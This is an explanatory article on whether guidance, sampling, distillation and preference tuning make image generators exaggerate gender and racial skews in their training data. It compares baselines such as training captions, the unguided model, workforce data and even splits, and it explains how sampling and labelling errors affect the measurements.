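# Do guidance, sampling, distillation and preference tuning make image generators exaggerate stereotypes in their training data?

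## How an image generator turns a prompt into a picture, and where a skew can grow

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, often gathered from the web. Some pairings are far more common than others in these collections, such as nurses with women or engineers with men. The generator tends to reproduce these pairings when a prompt leaves the attribute open, as "a photo of a doctor" does with gender. Researchers call such a prompt underspecified. A skewed association is a pairing, between something in the prompt and an attribute the prompt does not mention, that occurs more often than a stated baseline.

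Suppose 70% of the training images for an occupation show men, but the finished generator draws men 90% of the time when the prompt names the occupation without mentioning gender. The training frequency of men is 70%, and their generated frequency is 90%. The amplification is the difference, 20 percentage points in the direction the data already leaned. After the main training, developers and users make choices about speed, how closely the image should follow the prompt, and what people find attractive. Do those choices cause this kind of amplification?

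### Why the gap is surprising

Training ought to prevent it. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the training of a generative model as the search for weights that minimise a distance between the model's distribution of images and the distribution of the data. A standard distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single yes-or-no attribute with training frequency *p* and generated frequency *q* it comes to

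*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. At *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9 it is about 0.15 (in natural logarithms), and it grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, so a model that never drew a woman would pay an infinite penalty. The image generators discussed here train on a different loss, a denoising error, but a network that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the data distribution too. Overshooting the data counts as a mistake by the model's own training objective.

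*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) studies bias amplification in Stable Diffusion, an open generator whose training images are public. In its leading example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images. The size of that gap depends heavily on which training images are used for the comparison.

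The arithmetic above suggests that minimising the training objective does not make a network that fits its data well exaggerate the skews in that data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says instead that the core network often exaggerates these skews in order to minimise that objective. A network with too little capacity or training can fit the data poorly, but then it has failed to minimise the objective. There is also direct evidence that skew in the output does not depend on the weights alone. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) held trained models fixed and changed only how images were drawn from them, and the output was less skewed than the data under some settings and more skewed under others.

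### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train a diffusion model, developers mix an image with random noise in a random proportion and have a neural network estimate the clean image from the mixture. After many millions of these examples, the network can make a reasonable estimate at any level of noise. A flow model mixes image and noise along a straight line and learns the direction from one to the other. The difference matters little here. Many of these systems also work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels.

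Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the clean picture, then a procedure called the sampler moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate, and these two steps repeat.

The sampler moves in small steps instead of jumping straight to the network's estimate because a very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, and the network's best guess is roughly their average, which is a blur. For "a photo of a doctor", the early guess blends all the doctors that could still emerge, both men and women. Over the small steps, coarse structure forms before fine detail, and at some point the image becomes a picture of a man or of a woman. If the network and the sampler were both perfect, 70% of the starting noises in the example would become pictures of men. Anything that shifts the path before the picture settles on a man or a woman can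 change that share, and later shifts have much less effect on it.

A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into numbers. The denoising network receives these numbers at every step, so its estimates are for images that match the prompt, which is called conditioning. Developers usually use a pretrained encoder and leave its weights unchanged. Smith and colleagues identify the encoder as the first place where a skew can enter. If the encoding of "doctor" is already close to those of male words, generation is skewed toward men before denoising begins. During training, developers also replace the caption with an empty one, typically in one in ten cases, so the same network learns to denoise without a description. Its output for this null prompt is called the unconditional prediction.

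Three settings govern the sampling, and a user can often change them without touching the weights.

The sampler is the rule that turns each estimate into the next, slightly cleaner image. Some samplers are deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture, while others add fresh noise along the way.

The step count is the number of steps the generator takes to turn noise into a picture. Early diffusion models took about a thousand, and later samplers cut this to around twenty with little visible loss of quality. With fewer steps, each one is longer and ends further from the path that an exact calculation would follow.

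The guidance scale, written *w*, sets how hard the sampler pushes towards the prompt. In classifier-free guidance, the usual method, the network makes two predictions at each step, a conditional one with the prompt and an unconditional one with the null prompt. The sampler starts from the unconditional prediction and moves towards the conditional one in proportion to *w*. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect, at *w* = 1 the sampler uses the conditional prediction alone, and above 1 it goes past that prediction. Roos and colleagues write the scale as 1 + *w*, so their *w* = 0 corresponds to *w* = 1 here. Lai and colleagues note that values above 1 strengthen the match with the prompt and typically reduce diversity. This is a reason to suspect that guidance exaggerates stereotypes, since the rarer gender in an occupation is part of that diversity.

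In practice, generators usually overshoot. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a recent generator that by default takes 20 steps at a guidance scale of 5. Generators are trained to match the distribution at *w* = 1, which few users ever see.

### What developers do to the model after the main training

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher in fewer steps. The student needs between one and a handful where the teacher needs dozens, and it need not be a smaller network. It can learn to reproduce the teacher's path from noise to image, or only the overall distribution of the teacher's pictures. Either way, it imitates output that may already carry the effects of guidance. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, defines guidance distillation as training a student to match a teacher that runs at a guidance scale above 1. Such a student needs no guidance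 when it generates, because its weights already include the effect of guidance. Running it without guidance is therefore not equivalent to running its teacher at *w* = 1.

A reward model is a network, separate from the generator, that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score. Developers commonly train it on human choices. People see two images for the same prompt and pick one, and training pushes the chosen image's score above the other's. The scores affect the pictures users get only if someone uses them to select images or to train the generator.

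Preference tuning changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher or agree better with human choices. In the reinforcement-learning version, the generator produces images, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, the tuned model concentrates on whatever scores best and loses variety. A simpler method, Diffusion-DPO, learns directly from the pairs of winners and losers and needs no separate reward model. If images of men score a little higher for some occupation, tuning will raise their share, even though no one asked the raters about gender.

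Developers order these stages differently. The Lens developers pre-train, then apply reinforcement learning on 8,406 prompts, with a general-purpose language-and-vision model marking each image against a written checklist. They then distil the result into a four-step version that runs without guidance. *Z-Image* (2025) instead describes fine-tuning after pre-training on selected high-quality images, with the stated aim of narrowing the range of output. Its developers then distil the model, going from about 100 network calls per image to 8 steps, and apply preference tuning last. During fine-tuning they balance the data across concepts to preserve rare subjects and artistic styles, but the mix of people within a concept can still change. For example, surgeons can keep their share of the data while female surgeons become rarer. Because Lens is distilled after reinforcement learning, a skew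 in its four-step version may come from either stage, and telling them apart requires measuring the model between the two.

By default, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before Lens receives it, turning vague requests into detailed ones. The Lens team calls this standard practice in modern systems. A request for "a doctor" may then reach the generator with gender, age and clothing filled in. If so, any skew in those details comes from the rewriting and not from the image model. Anyone testing the effect of guidance or tuning therefore has to switch the rewriter off, or at least keep a record of what it wrote.

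### Copied, enlarged and new skews

The word "bias" covers several situations in this literature. If 70% of the training images show men and 70% of the generated images do too, the generator has copied a skew. If 90% of the generated images do, it has enlarged the skew. If the training data were evenly split but 80% of the generated images show men, the skew is new. A new skew need not involve people. The Z-Image developers, for example, found that a standard distillation method shifted the colours of the student's pictures away from those of its teacher.

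Only a skew that is new or larger than in the training data is evidence that something after the main training exaggerates stereotypes. A skew copied from the data can do just as much harm, and Seshadri and colleagues remark that merely preserving a skew may be undesirable, but guidance or tuning did not cause it.

Published figures often don't show whether a model amplified the skew in its training data or only replicated it. Roos and colleagues point out that comparing generated images with real-world statistics leaves this question open. Suppose 60% of the people in an occupation are men, but men make up 90% of the people shown in both the training images and the output. The output exaggerates reality by 30 percentage points but does not exaggerate the training data. Smith and colleagues define amplification bias as a shift of proportions away from those in the training data, which taken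 literally includes a move from 70% down to 55%. Here, amplification means only a shift further in the direction of the existing skew, so such a move counts as a reduction.

### What a classifier can see

All these percentages depend on sorting the people in the images into groups. Because there are thousands of images, researchers use classifiers, which rely on appearance. For generated images, appearance is the only evidence available. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that a generated person has no gender identity that a label could get wrong, only a gender that viewers perceive. The training images, however, show real people, whom a label may misclassify.

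Most audits use only two gender labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a large web dataset, gives the usual reasons: visual cues are a poor guide to non-binary identity, and automatic methods handle it badly. Adding a third label does not solve the problem. In a test reported in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a vision-language model could also answer "nonbinary", and did so for 332 of 5,675,715 depicted people. The generators may hardly ever draw non-binary people, or the labelling model may hardly ever use the word, and the test cannot separate these explanations. Audits also often exclude ambiguous faces. Seshadri and colleagues, for instance, kept only images for which their classifier was at least 90% confident.

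Racial categories are even coarser. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses four, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino/Hispanic because classifiers confuse them with other groups. Within those four, two of the three classifiers tested identified race correctly for 95–96% of faces and gender for more than 99%. These faces were generated to show a known group, so they were probably easier to classify than faces from an underspecified prompt.

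Detectors can also make more errors on one gender than the other. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) found that every detector it compared was less accurate on women than on men. The commercial tool Face++ was right for 98% of men but only 77% of women. If each error turns one gender into the other, a detector with those rates would measure the opening example as a rise from about 76% to 91%, an amplification of 15 points instead of the true 20.

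A headcount also doesn't measure how people are portrayed. *Strike a POSE* (2026) prompts generators for women and men in the same 20 occupations and compares the pictures, including how often each gender is shown working. A generator could draw equal numbers of women and men but still show one gender working more often.

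## Choosing the baseline: training data, the unguided model, real-world statistics or an even split

Amplification is the percentage of generated images with an attribute minus a baseline percentage, so the choice of baseline can change its size and even its sign. Researchers use four baselines. One is the training data, measured as the share of training images with the attribute. Another is the unguided model, which is the same generator run at *w* = 1. Many studies use real-world statistics, usually the shares of women and men in an occupation from a labour survey. Others use an even split, which gives every group the same share.

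The figures in this table are invented. They describe a generator that, at a guidance scale of 7.5, shows men in 88% of its pictures of land surveyors.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Men in the baseline | Output minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, all captions that mention surveyors | 70% | +18 points |
| Training images, only captions without gender words | 78% | +10 points |
| Same generator at *w* = 1 | 80% | +8 points |
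| Surveyors in the workforce | 92% | −4 points |
| Even split | 50% | +38 points |

A critic could say that this generator exaggerates the share of male surveyors by 18 points, and its developer could say that it shows a larger share of women than the profession employs. Both would be right, because they use different baselines. Comparing the output with the training data can show that the generator departs from what it learned, but not which stage caused the departure. Comparing it with the unguided model's output isolates the effect of guidance, but that output already includes any skew in the weights. Workforce figures show whether the pictures would mislead someone about the profession, but not why. Comparing the output with an even split measures how far it is from a chosen goal.

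The training data have two rows because "the training images of surveyors" can mean more than one set of images. The choice of set accounts for much of the amplification that researchers first measured in Stable Diffusion.

### Captions that state gender and prompts that do not

Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations. Both versions were trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each occupation, the researchers randomly selected 500 training images whose English captions contained its name. They then generated 500 images per occupation from each of four prompts, asking for a photo of the face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. They kept the default settings (a guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 steps) and used the same classifier to label the people in the training and generated images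 as women or men.

If *T* is the percentage of women in an occupation's training images and *G* the percentage in its generated images, their measure of amplification is

|*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|,

which is the growth in the distance from an even split. Women made up 88.8% of the nurses in the training images and 100% of those generated from the face prompt, so nurses score 50 − 38.8 = 11.2 points. Averaged over occupations and prompts, the score was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

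But on average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, while none of the prompts did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, among the training images of mechanics, captions stated gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men.

Women appear in 17.6% of the training images of mechanics. Excluding images whose captions state gender removes about two thirds of those women but less than a third of the men, so women appear in about 9% of the remaining images. A generator that had learned its data perfectly would draw roughly 9% women for a prompt resembling the remaining captions, and a researcher who expected 17.6% would report an amplification that the generator did not cause. Version 1.4 drew 1.6% women for the face prompt, so the correction reduces the gap for mechanics from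 16 points to about 7.

Seshadri and colleagues corrected for the mismatch in several ways, with these results for version 1.4:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 points |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts, all captions | 0.68 points |
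| Captions used as prompts, only those that do not state gender | 2.05 points |

The similarity restriction addresses differences between captions and prompts other than gender words. A random caption containing "president" may be about the head of a charity or a basketball executive, whereas the generated images showed a head of state, often an American one. To find closer matches, the researchers used a separate language model to convert captions and prompts into numerical vectors, then kept the 500 captions nearest to each prompt. For "president", these were mostly about world leaders.

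The 4.35 points left after both restrictions vary widely with the wording of the prompt. The average was 1.11 points for the face prompt, which is not significantly different from zero, and a statistically significant 8.72 points for the portrait prompt. The wording also had a large effect on individual occupations. Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys in portrait photos and 65.1% in photos of attorneys at work.

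For the last two rows of the table, the researchers changed the prompts instead of the training sample. They gave the generator the exact training captions and compared the new images with the originals. Amplification almost vanished, and it stayed nearly as low when a language model paraphrased the captions first (0.69 points for all captions and 2.49 for captions that did not state a gender), so memorised captions do not explain the result.

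### Do the corrections remove an artefact or change the question?

If the question is whether the generator exaggerates what it learned, leaving out the captions that state gender removes an artefact from the comparison. The network is trained to reproduce the images that go with a given text. "Female mechanic" and "mechanic" are different texts, so the images generated for "mechanic" should be compared only with training images whose captions also leave gender unstated.

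The correction doesn't change what someone who types "mechanic" sees, though. The training data contain more women than the output shows, but mostly under captions worded differently from that prompt. Under the corrected figure, the cause is mainly how people write captions rather than the generator, so Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

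Selecting captions by similarity is more debatable. It is clearly right to match the sense of "president", but the vectors used for matching may carry gender associations of their own. No rule fixes how similar a caption must be, so a researcher could keep narrowing the selection until the gap looked small.

Using captions as prompts avoids that choice, but it tests prompts that often indicate gender. When a caption stated a gender, the generator followed it in 98.41% of cases. These captions therefore left little room for amplification, and they pull the average down to 0.68. The figure of 2.05 for the other captions is more informative, but even these often mention clothes or activities that hint at gender, unlike a bare "photo of a mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues call this experiment a lower bound, and it provides little evidence about vague prompts, where the generator has the most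 freedom.

The researchers also left out every occupation whose majority gender switched between the training images and the output, because its skew had reversed rather than grown or shrunk. This decision matters as much as all the caption corrections. For the face prompt in version 1.4, it removes 14 of the 62 occupations, including surgeons, who went from 30.2% women in the training images to 82.5% in the output, and supervisors, who went from 65.2% to 18.3%. The other 48 occupations average 10.24 points of amplification before any caption correction.

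If amplification means movement in the direction of the existing skew, those 14 occupations should count as negative, because they moved strongly against it. Including them as negatives, using the percentages the paper lists for each occupation, lowers the average for the face prompt from 10.24 points to about 1. Excluding them biases the average upward, because an occupation near 50% is counted when it moves with its skew but left out when it moves far enough the other way.

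The output was nevertheless more lopsided than the data. Over all 62 occupations, the distance from an even split grew by about 10.8 points for the face prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pushed many occupations towards a single gender, often not the one the training images favoured. The shifts for individual occupations were far larger than the averages.

### Larger samples of the training data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* offers a baseline for thousands of words instead of 62. The researchers labelled the people in a 400-million-image dataset related to Stable Diffusion's training set. For each social category, they took the images that show only women or only men and computed the share that show women. They then compared these shares with output from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line fitted to the training shares accounted for 63–64% of the variation in the output.

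This is good evidence that the data largely determine which categories lean female and which lean male. It does not measure amplification, because a generator that exaggerated every skew by the same proportion would also fit a straight line. The baseline also includes captions that state gender, so it has the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues corrected.

A large sample can mislead if it is loosely matched. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) compared 88,714 face images from LAION-5B with 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a later version of Stable Diffusion, produced for "a photo of a person". Relative to the LAION sample, SDXL added a skew towards men, who made up about half of the sample but 65% of the generated people. It also reduced the skew towards White people, whose share fell from 63% of the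 sample to 47% of the output.

AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot fully explain SDXL's biases, but their comparison is too loose to establish this. They drew their sample from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B, which is not the exact set SDXL was trained on, and developers filter such collections in ways that can change who appears in them. They also kept only images tagged with at least one of "face", "person", "child", "woman" and "man". Many of these captions therefore include a gendered word, while the prompt uses only "person". If images captioned "person" show men more often than this mixture does, the generator could produce 65% men without exaggerating its training data. A fairer test would use only captions that contain "person" and don't specify gender.

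Researchers who train their own generators can avoid this problem. Roos and colleagues trained small models on datasets with a known share of images that followed the skew, so they didn't have to estimate that share by searching captions or checking a sample. Results from such models may not apply to a generator trained on billions of web images.

### Workforce statistics and even splits

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data as its baseline. The team generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion, then assigned each face to the demographic group whose average photograph it most resembled, using a standard set of face photographs. By this method, 99% of the generated software developers were White, compared with 56% in the US workforce.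 Every generated flight attendant was a woman, though women are only a slight majority of real ones. Most of the generated cooks were non-White and most of the generated chefs were White, although a larger share of real cooks than of real chefs identify as White.

These results show that the generated images misrepresent American occupations, and Bianchi and colleagues define amplification as the exaggeration of real-world correlations. They did not examine the training images, so their figures cannot show whether the model copied a skew from those images or enlarged it. Later papers sometimes blur the difference between exaggerating real-world correlations and exaggerating those in the training data. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites both Bianchi and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues as evidence that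 generators exaggerate imbalances in their training data.

Using a real-world baseline means choosing a country, among other choices. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared images of 75 professions with both American and global labour data. Against the global data, the average gap was 8.48 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11.37, so the gap varied widely between professions. Labour surveys are also based on how people describe themselves, while a classifier's labels are based on how people look. Labour surveys have no figures for some attributes, such as revealing clothing.

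The word "amplification" also doesn't show the direction of a gap. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports an "amplification gap" of 60 percentage points or more for social workers in several versions of Stable Diffusion. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those drawn by version 2.1. This severe distortion reverses the real-world skew rather than enlarging it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* separates the two cases by measuring whether an occupation's majority grew or shrank relative to the US workforce. Male majorities almost always grew, while female majorities grew in some occupations and shrank in others. A general drift towards drawing men would produce this pattern, and an average that ignores direction would conceal it.

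An even split is the easiest baseline to apply because it needs no data. The equal share depends on how many groups the researcher recognises. It is 25% with four racial categories and about 17% with six. An uneven output cannot show that training or sampling went wrong, because a model that perfectly reproduced skewed data would also be uneven. This baseline suits developers who have decided that their product should show groups equally, as AlDahoul and colleagues did when they built a modified SDXL that draws six racial groups in nearly equal numbers.

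### The unguided model as a baseline

The developers of many current generators do not release their training data, and datasets that were once public can become unavailable. LAION-5B, for example, is no longer publicly available. LAION also distributed web addresses instead of the pictures, so images disappear as links break. Researchers therefore need a baseline they can generate themselves.

Kim and colleagues supply the arithmetic for one. Let *Q*(*w*) be a group's share of the images at guidance scale *w*, and let *T* be its share in whatever target the researcher has chosen. With *w* = 1 as the reference, the total bias splits into two parts:

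*Q*(*w*) − *T* = [*Q*(*w*) − *Q*(1)] + [*Q*(1) − *T*].

The first bracket is the guidance bias, the shift that comes from turning guidance up. The second is the model bias, the gap that exists without that increase. For a model that developers have already debiased, Kim and colleagues use the guidance scale at which it was debiased as the reference.

The target appears only in the second bracket, so the guidance bias for surveyors in the invented example is 88 − 80 = 8 points whatever the target. The model bias is 10 points and the total bias is 18 if the target is all captions, but they are −12 and −4 if the target is the workforce. People can therefore agree that guidance added 8 points even if they disagree about the target or know nothing about the training data.

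This comparison uses the same weights, prompts and classifier on both sides, so the caption-prompt mismatch cannot distort it either. Whatever the captions taught the model is already present at *w* = 1. Later experiments show that the share can change considerably as the guidance scale rises. Seshadri and colleagues could not have isolated such a change, because they generated every image at a guidance scale of 7.5.

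Treating *Q*(1) as a stand-in for the training frequency further assumes that the unguided model reproduces its data. Kim and colleagues assume this without testing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and fashion photographs without prompts or guidance, then compared attribute frequencies in 10,000 generated images with those in real images from the same dataset. For clear-cut attributes, the average shift was at best 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for fashion. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points, part of which reflects the classifier's cutoff.

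These shifts are small next to the gaps in the studies above. But they are absolute values, so they do not show whether a skew grew or shrank, and the models took no prompts, so the shifts exclude any skew a text encoder might have added. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) also gives reason for caution, because its basic model nearly matched the proportions in its training data, while models with more encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into more abstract features, exaggerated them. On celebrity faces, where 58.32% of the training images show women, the deeper models increased that share. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts in a smaller model, but they varied the network's width, not its depth, so the two findings do not conflict.

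The unguided model is thus a sound baseline for the effect of guidance and a rougher one for the training data. It is not always available, because a user of a commercial service may be unable to set *w* = 1, and a generator distilled from a guided teacher has no setting that removes the guidance. Unguided images are also often lower in quality, and malformed faces are harder to classify.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

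To show that a generator exaggerates stereotypes in its training data, researchers need to compare its output with training images whose captions resemble the test prompts. They should also report the result for all captions, because the difference between the two results shows how much of the apparent exaggeration comes from the way people write captions. If the training data aren't public, researchers have to make a narrower claim.

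To show that guidance causes an exaggeration, a researcher should compare the guided output with the same model's output at *w* = 1, using the same prompts. To test the sampler, the step count or added noise, the researcher should keep the weights fixed and change only that setting. For preference tuning, the right baseline is the model just before tuning. For distillation, it is the teacher at the guidance scale the student was trained to match. Running the teacher at *w* = 1 as well shows how much of the student's skew comes from the teacher's guidance.

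Comparing generated pictures with workforce statistics for a named country and year can show whether the pictures misrepresent an occupation. An even split shows only how far they are from a chosen target, and researchers who use one should say who chose it and why.

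## Measuring how often the association appears in the output

Researchers usually have to estimate how often the association appears in the generated images and in the training data from samples of images with imperfect labels. Chance and labelling errors can each produce a difference of several percentage points, so researchers have to show that the shift they report is larger than these errors could explain.

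Whatever the baseline, researchers choose underspecified prompts, generate images while recording the seeds and settings, label every image, calculate the share that shows the attribute, attach an interval, and then compare the result with the baseline. It is safest to settle the prompts, the labelling question and the rules for discarding images before seeing any results, as Yin, Xu and colleagues did in *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of how the output changes when a fast generator replaces a slow one.

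### Prompts and seeds

Wording strongly affected the results for attorneys in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, and even smaller changes can matter. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label the gender of faces generated by Stable Diffusion. Women made up 22.6% of the faces for the prompt "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% for "A photo with the face of a person".

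Using several templates makes the result depend less on any one phrase. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used five templates for each occupation, including "a headshot of a" and "a person working as a", and generated 20 images from each. The 20 seeds, the number of steps (30) and the guidance scale (7.5) stayed the same throughout. Researchers can record the seed, the number that determines the random starting noise, so that others can reproduce an image. They can also reuse it to compare two settings image by image.

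### How accurate are the labels?

Some labellers are classifiers built for faces, and others are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. Roos and colleagues, for example, asked one such model, LLaVA, whether the person in each image was male, yes or no.

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic labellers on 1,000 generated images covering both sexes, four racial categories and three age groups. Ten trained annotators supplied the reference labels. CLIP, the oldest of the six labellers, scores how well an image matches a phrase. The other five are vision-language models.

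| Labeller | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

A labeller that is accurate on sex may still be inaccurate on race or age. Two of the labellers did little better on age than random guessing among three groups. Fine-tuning InternVL on 195,028 labelled face photographs removed most of its errors.

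These accuracies do not carry over to other studies. CLIP labelled race correctly for 71.4% of the images here but for 95–96% in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. For gender, its accuracy was 87.2% here but averaged 98.7% in the study by Teo and colleagues. The images, the categories and the version of CLIP can all affect accuracy, so researchers need to check a labeller on pictures from the generator they are testing. The three labellers in the multi-person study agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement alone does not show that labellers are accurate, because those trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes.

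For race, even the reference labels are uncertain. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort people into five categories and compared its answers with labels from two members of the research team. The two annotators disagreed with each other, and they read some features that belong to the Hispanic category as White. The racial shares calculated from such labels therefore reflect how one observer sees the images, and another observer could reasonably give different figures.

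### The share and its interval

Suppose a researcher generates *N* images for a prompt. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if image *x* fits the stereotype and 0 if it does not. The estimated generated frequency is

*q̂* = [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)] / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

which is simply the share of images that fit. For several prompts, Roos and colleagues generate the same number of images from each and average the shares.

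The measured share comes with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If 70 of 100 images show men, the interval runs from about 60% to 79%. The lower limit is the true share at which 70 or more of the 100 images would show men only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which 70 or fewer would. The method is conservative, so at least 95% of such intervals contain the true share.

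With an interval this wide, a researcher could easily miss a shift of five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, a researcher needs about 1,250 images at each setting. Many audits use far fewer for each prompt. Luo and colleagues generated eight, which can be enough for an average over thousands of prompts but gives only a very rough estimate for any one of them. If seven of eight pictures show men, the interval runs from 47% to 99.7%.

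Reusing seeds can make the comparison much more precise. A researcher might generate 1,000 images at one guidance scale, then generate them again from the same seeds at a higher one. If 60 images change from a woman to a man, 20 change from a man to a woman, and the rest keep the same gender, the share of men rises by (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 images and shares of 70% and 74%, the margin would be about 3.9 points, so the same rise would be barely distinguishable from chance. Reusing seeds improves precision more when more images keep the same gender after the setting changes.

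### Correcting for labelling errors

Larger samples do not remove labelling errors, but a simple correction can if the researcher knows how often they occur. Let *a* be the chance that the labeller recognises a man as a man, and *b* the chance that it recognises a woman as a woman. If the true share of men is *q*, the labeller reports

*r* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*),

because it counts the men it gets right and the women it gets wrong. Solving for *q* gives

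*q* = (*r* − 1 + *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

If a labeller is right 97% of the time for both genders and labels 90% of the images as men, the estimated true share is (0.90 − 0.03)/0.94, or about 92.6%. The same formula corrects the limits of the interval, so with 1,000 images, roughly 88–92% becomes roughly 90–94%.

Teo and colleagues proposed this correction for image generators and tested it on hand-labelled faces. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.8%. The uncorrected error was about 5% of the true share, larger than some of the fairness improvements that earlier papers reported using the same classifier.

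The correction also works on amplification. If the error rates are the same for both sets of images, mislabelling multiplies the difference between their shares by *a* + *b* − 1. For the Face++ rates in the opening section (98% for men and 77% for women), this factor is 0.75. Dividing the measured difference of 15 points by 0.75 gives the true difference of 20 points.

The formula needs a separate accuracy for each group because an average can hide large differences. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an attractiveness classifier was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. Error rates can also depend on a second attribute, such as skin tone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit found commercial gender classifiers made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women.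 If a higher guidance scale changed the skin tones in the pictures, it could therefore change the measured share of women even if the true share stayed the same.

Labelling errors especially distort a comparison when they differ between the two sets of images. Yin and colleagues simulated such errors in their comparisons of fast and slow generators. Random errors on 10% of all images hardly changed the ranking of the fast generators by size of shift. But an extra 5% of errors on the fast generator's images alone created a false shift of about 3 points, and an extra 10% created one of about 6. In a check against human labels, accuracy was 3.1 points lower for the four fast generators with the largest shifts than for the slow ones, with an interval from 7.9 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Yin and colleagues interpret this as no evidence of unequal error, but the interval includes gaps large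 enough to matter.

A correction also depends on how well the classifier's accuracy is known. *Newer Is Not Fairer* checked its classifier on 50 images and found 48 correct, or 96%, with an interval from 86% to 99.5%. If the classifier is right 99.5% of the time for both genders, a reported share of 90% implies a true share of 90.4%. If it is right only 90% of the time, the same reported share implies a true share of 100%. At accuracies below 90%, the formula returns an impossible share of more than 100%. Checking a few hundred images of each gender would narrow this range considerably.

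### Images that get no label

Some images have no clear face, and others can't be labelled with confidence. Studies usually discard both, which can skew the results unless the discarded images have the same mix of people as the rest. Roos and colleagues kept a Stable Diffusion image only if a detector found exactly one face, with confidence above 0.95 and at least 10 pixels from every edge. This left 5,990 images at 6 sampling steps and 673 at 250, partly because they generated fewer images at higher step counts. The published counts don't show how much of the difference comes from discarding.

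The discard rate limits how far discarding images can distort the measured share. Suppose a study discards 10% of its images and 80% of the rest show men. The share among all images would be 72% if every discarded image showed a woman and 82% if every one showed a man. If the ranges calculated this way for two settings don't overlap, discarding alone cannot explain the difference between them. The ranges are often too wide for this test to be conclusive, in which case people can label a sample of the discarded images.

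Yin and colleagues' labeller could not classify the background in 12.5% of the images from one slow generator and 5.5% of those from its fast replacement. Counting "unknown" as a separate category roughly doubled the measured shift in backgrounds.

Requiring a label for every image avoids gaps in the data but can add errors. *Newer Is Not Fairer* ran its classifier in a mode that returns a gender even when it finds no face. Prompt fidelity, meaning whether the picture shows the right occupation, is a separate matter.

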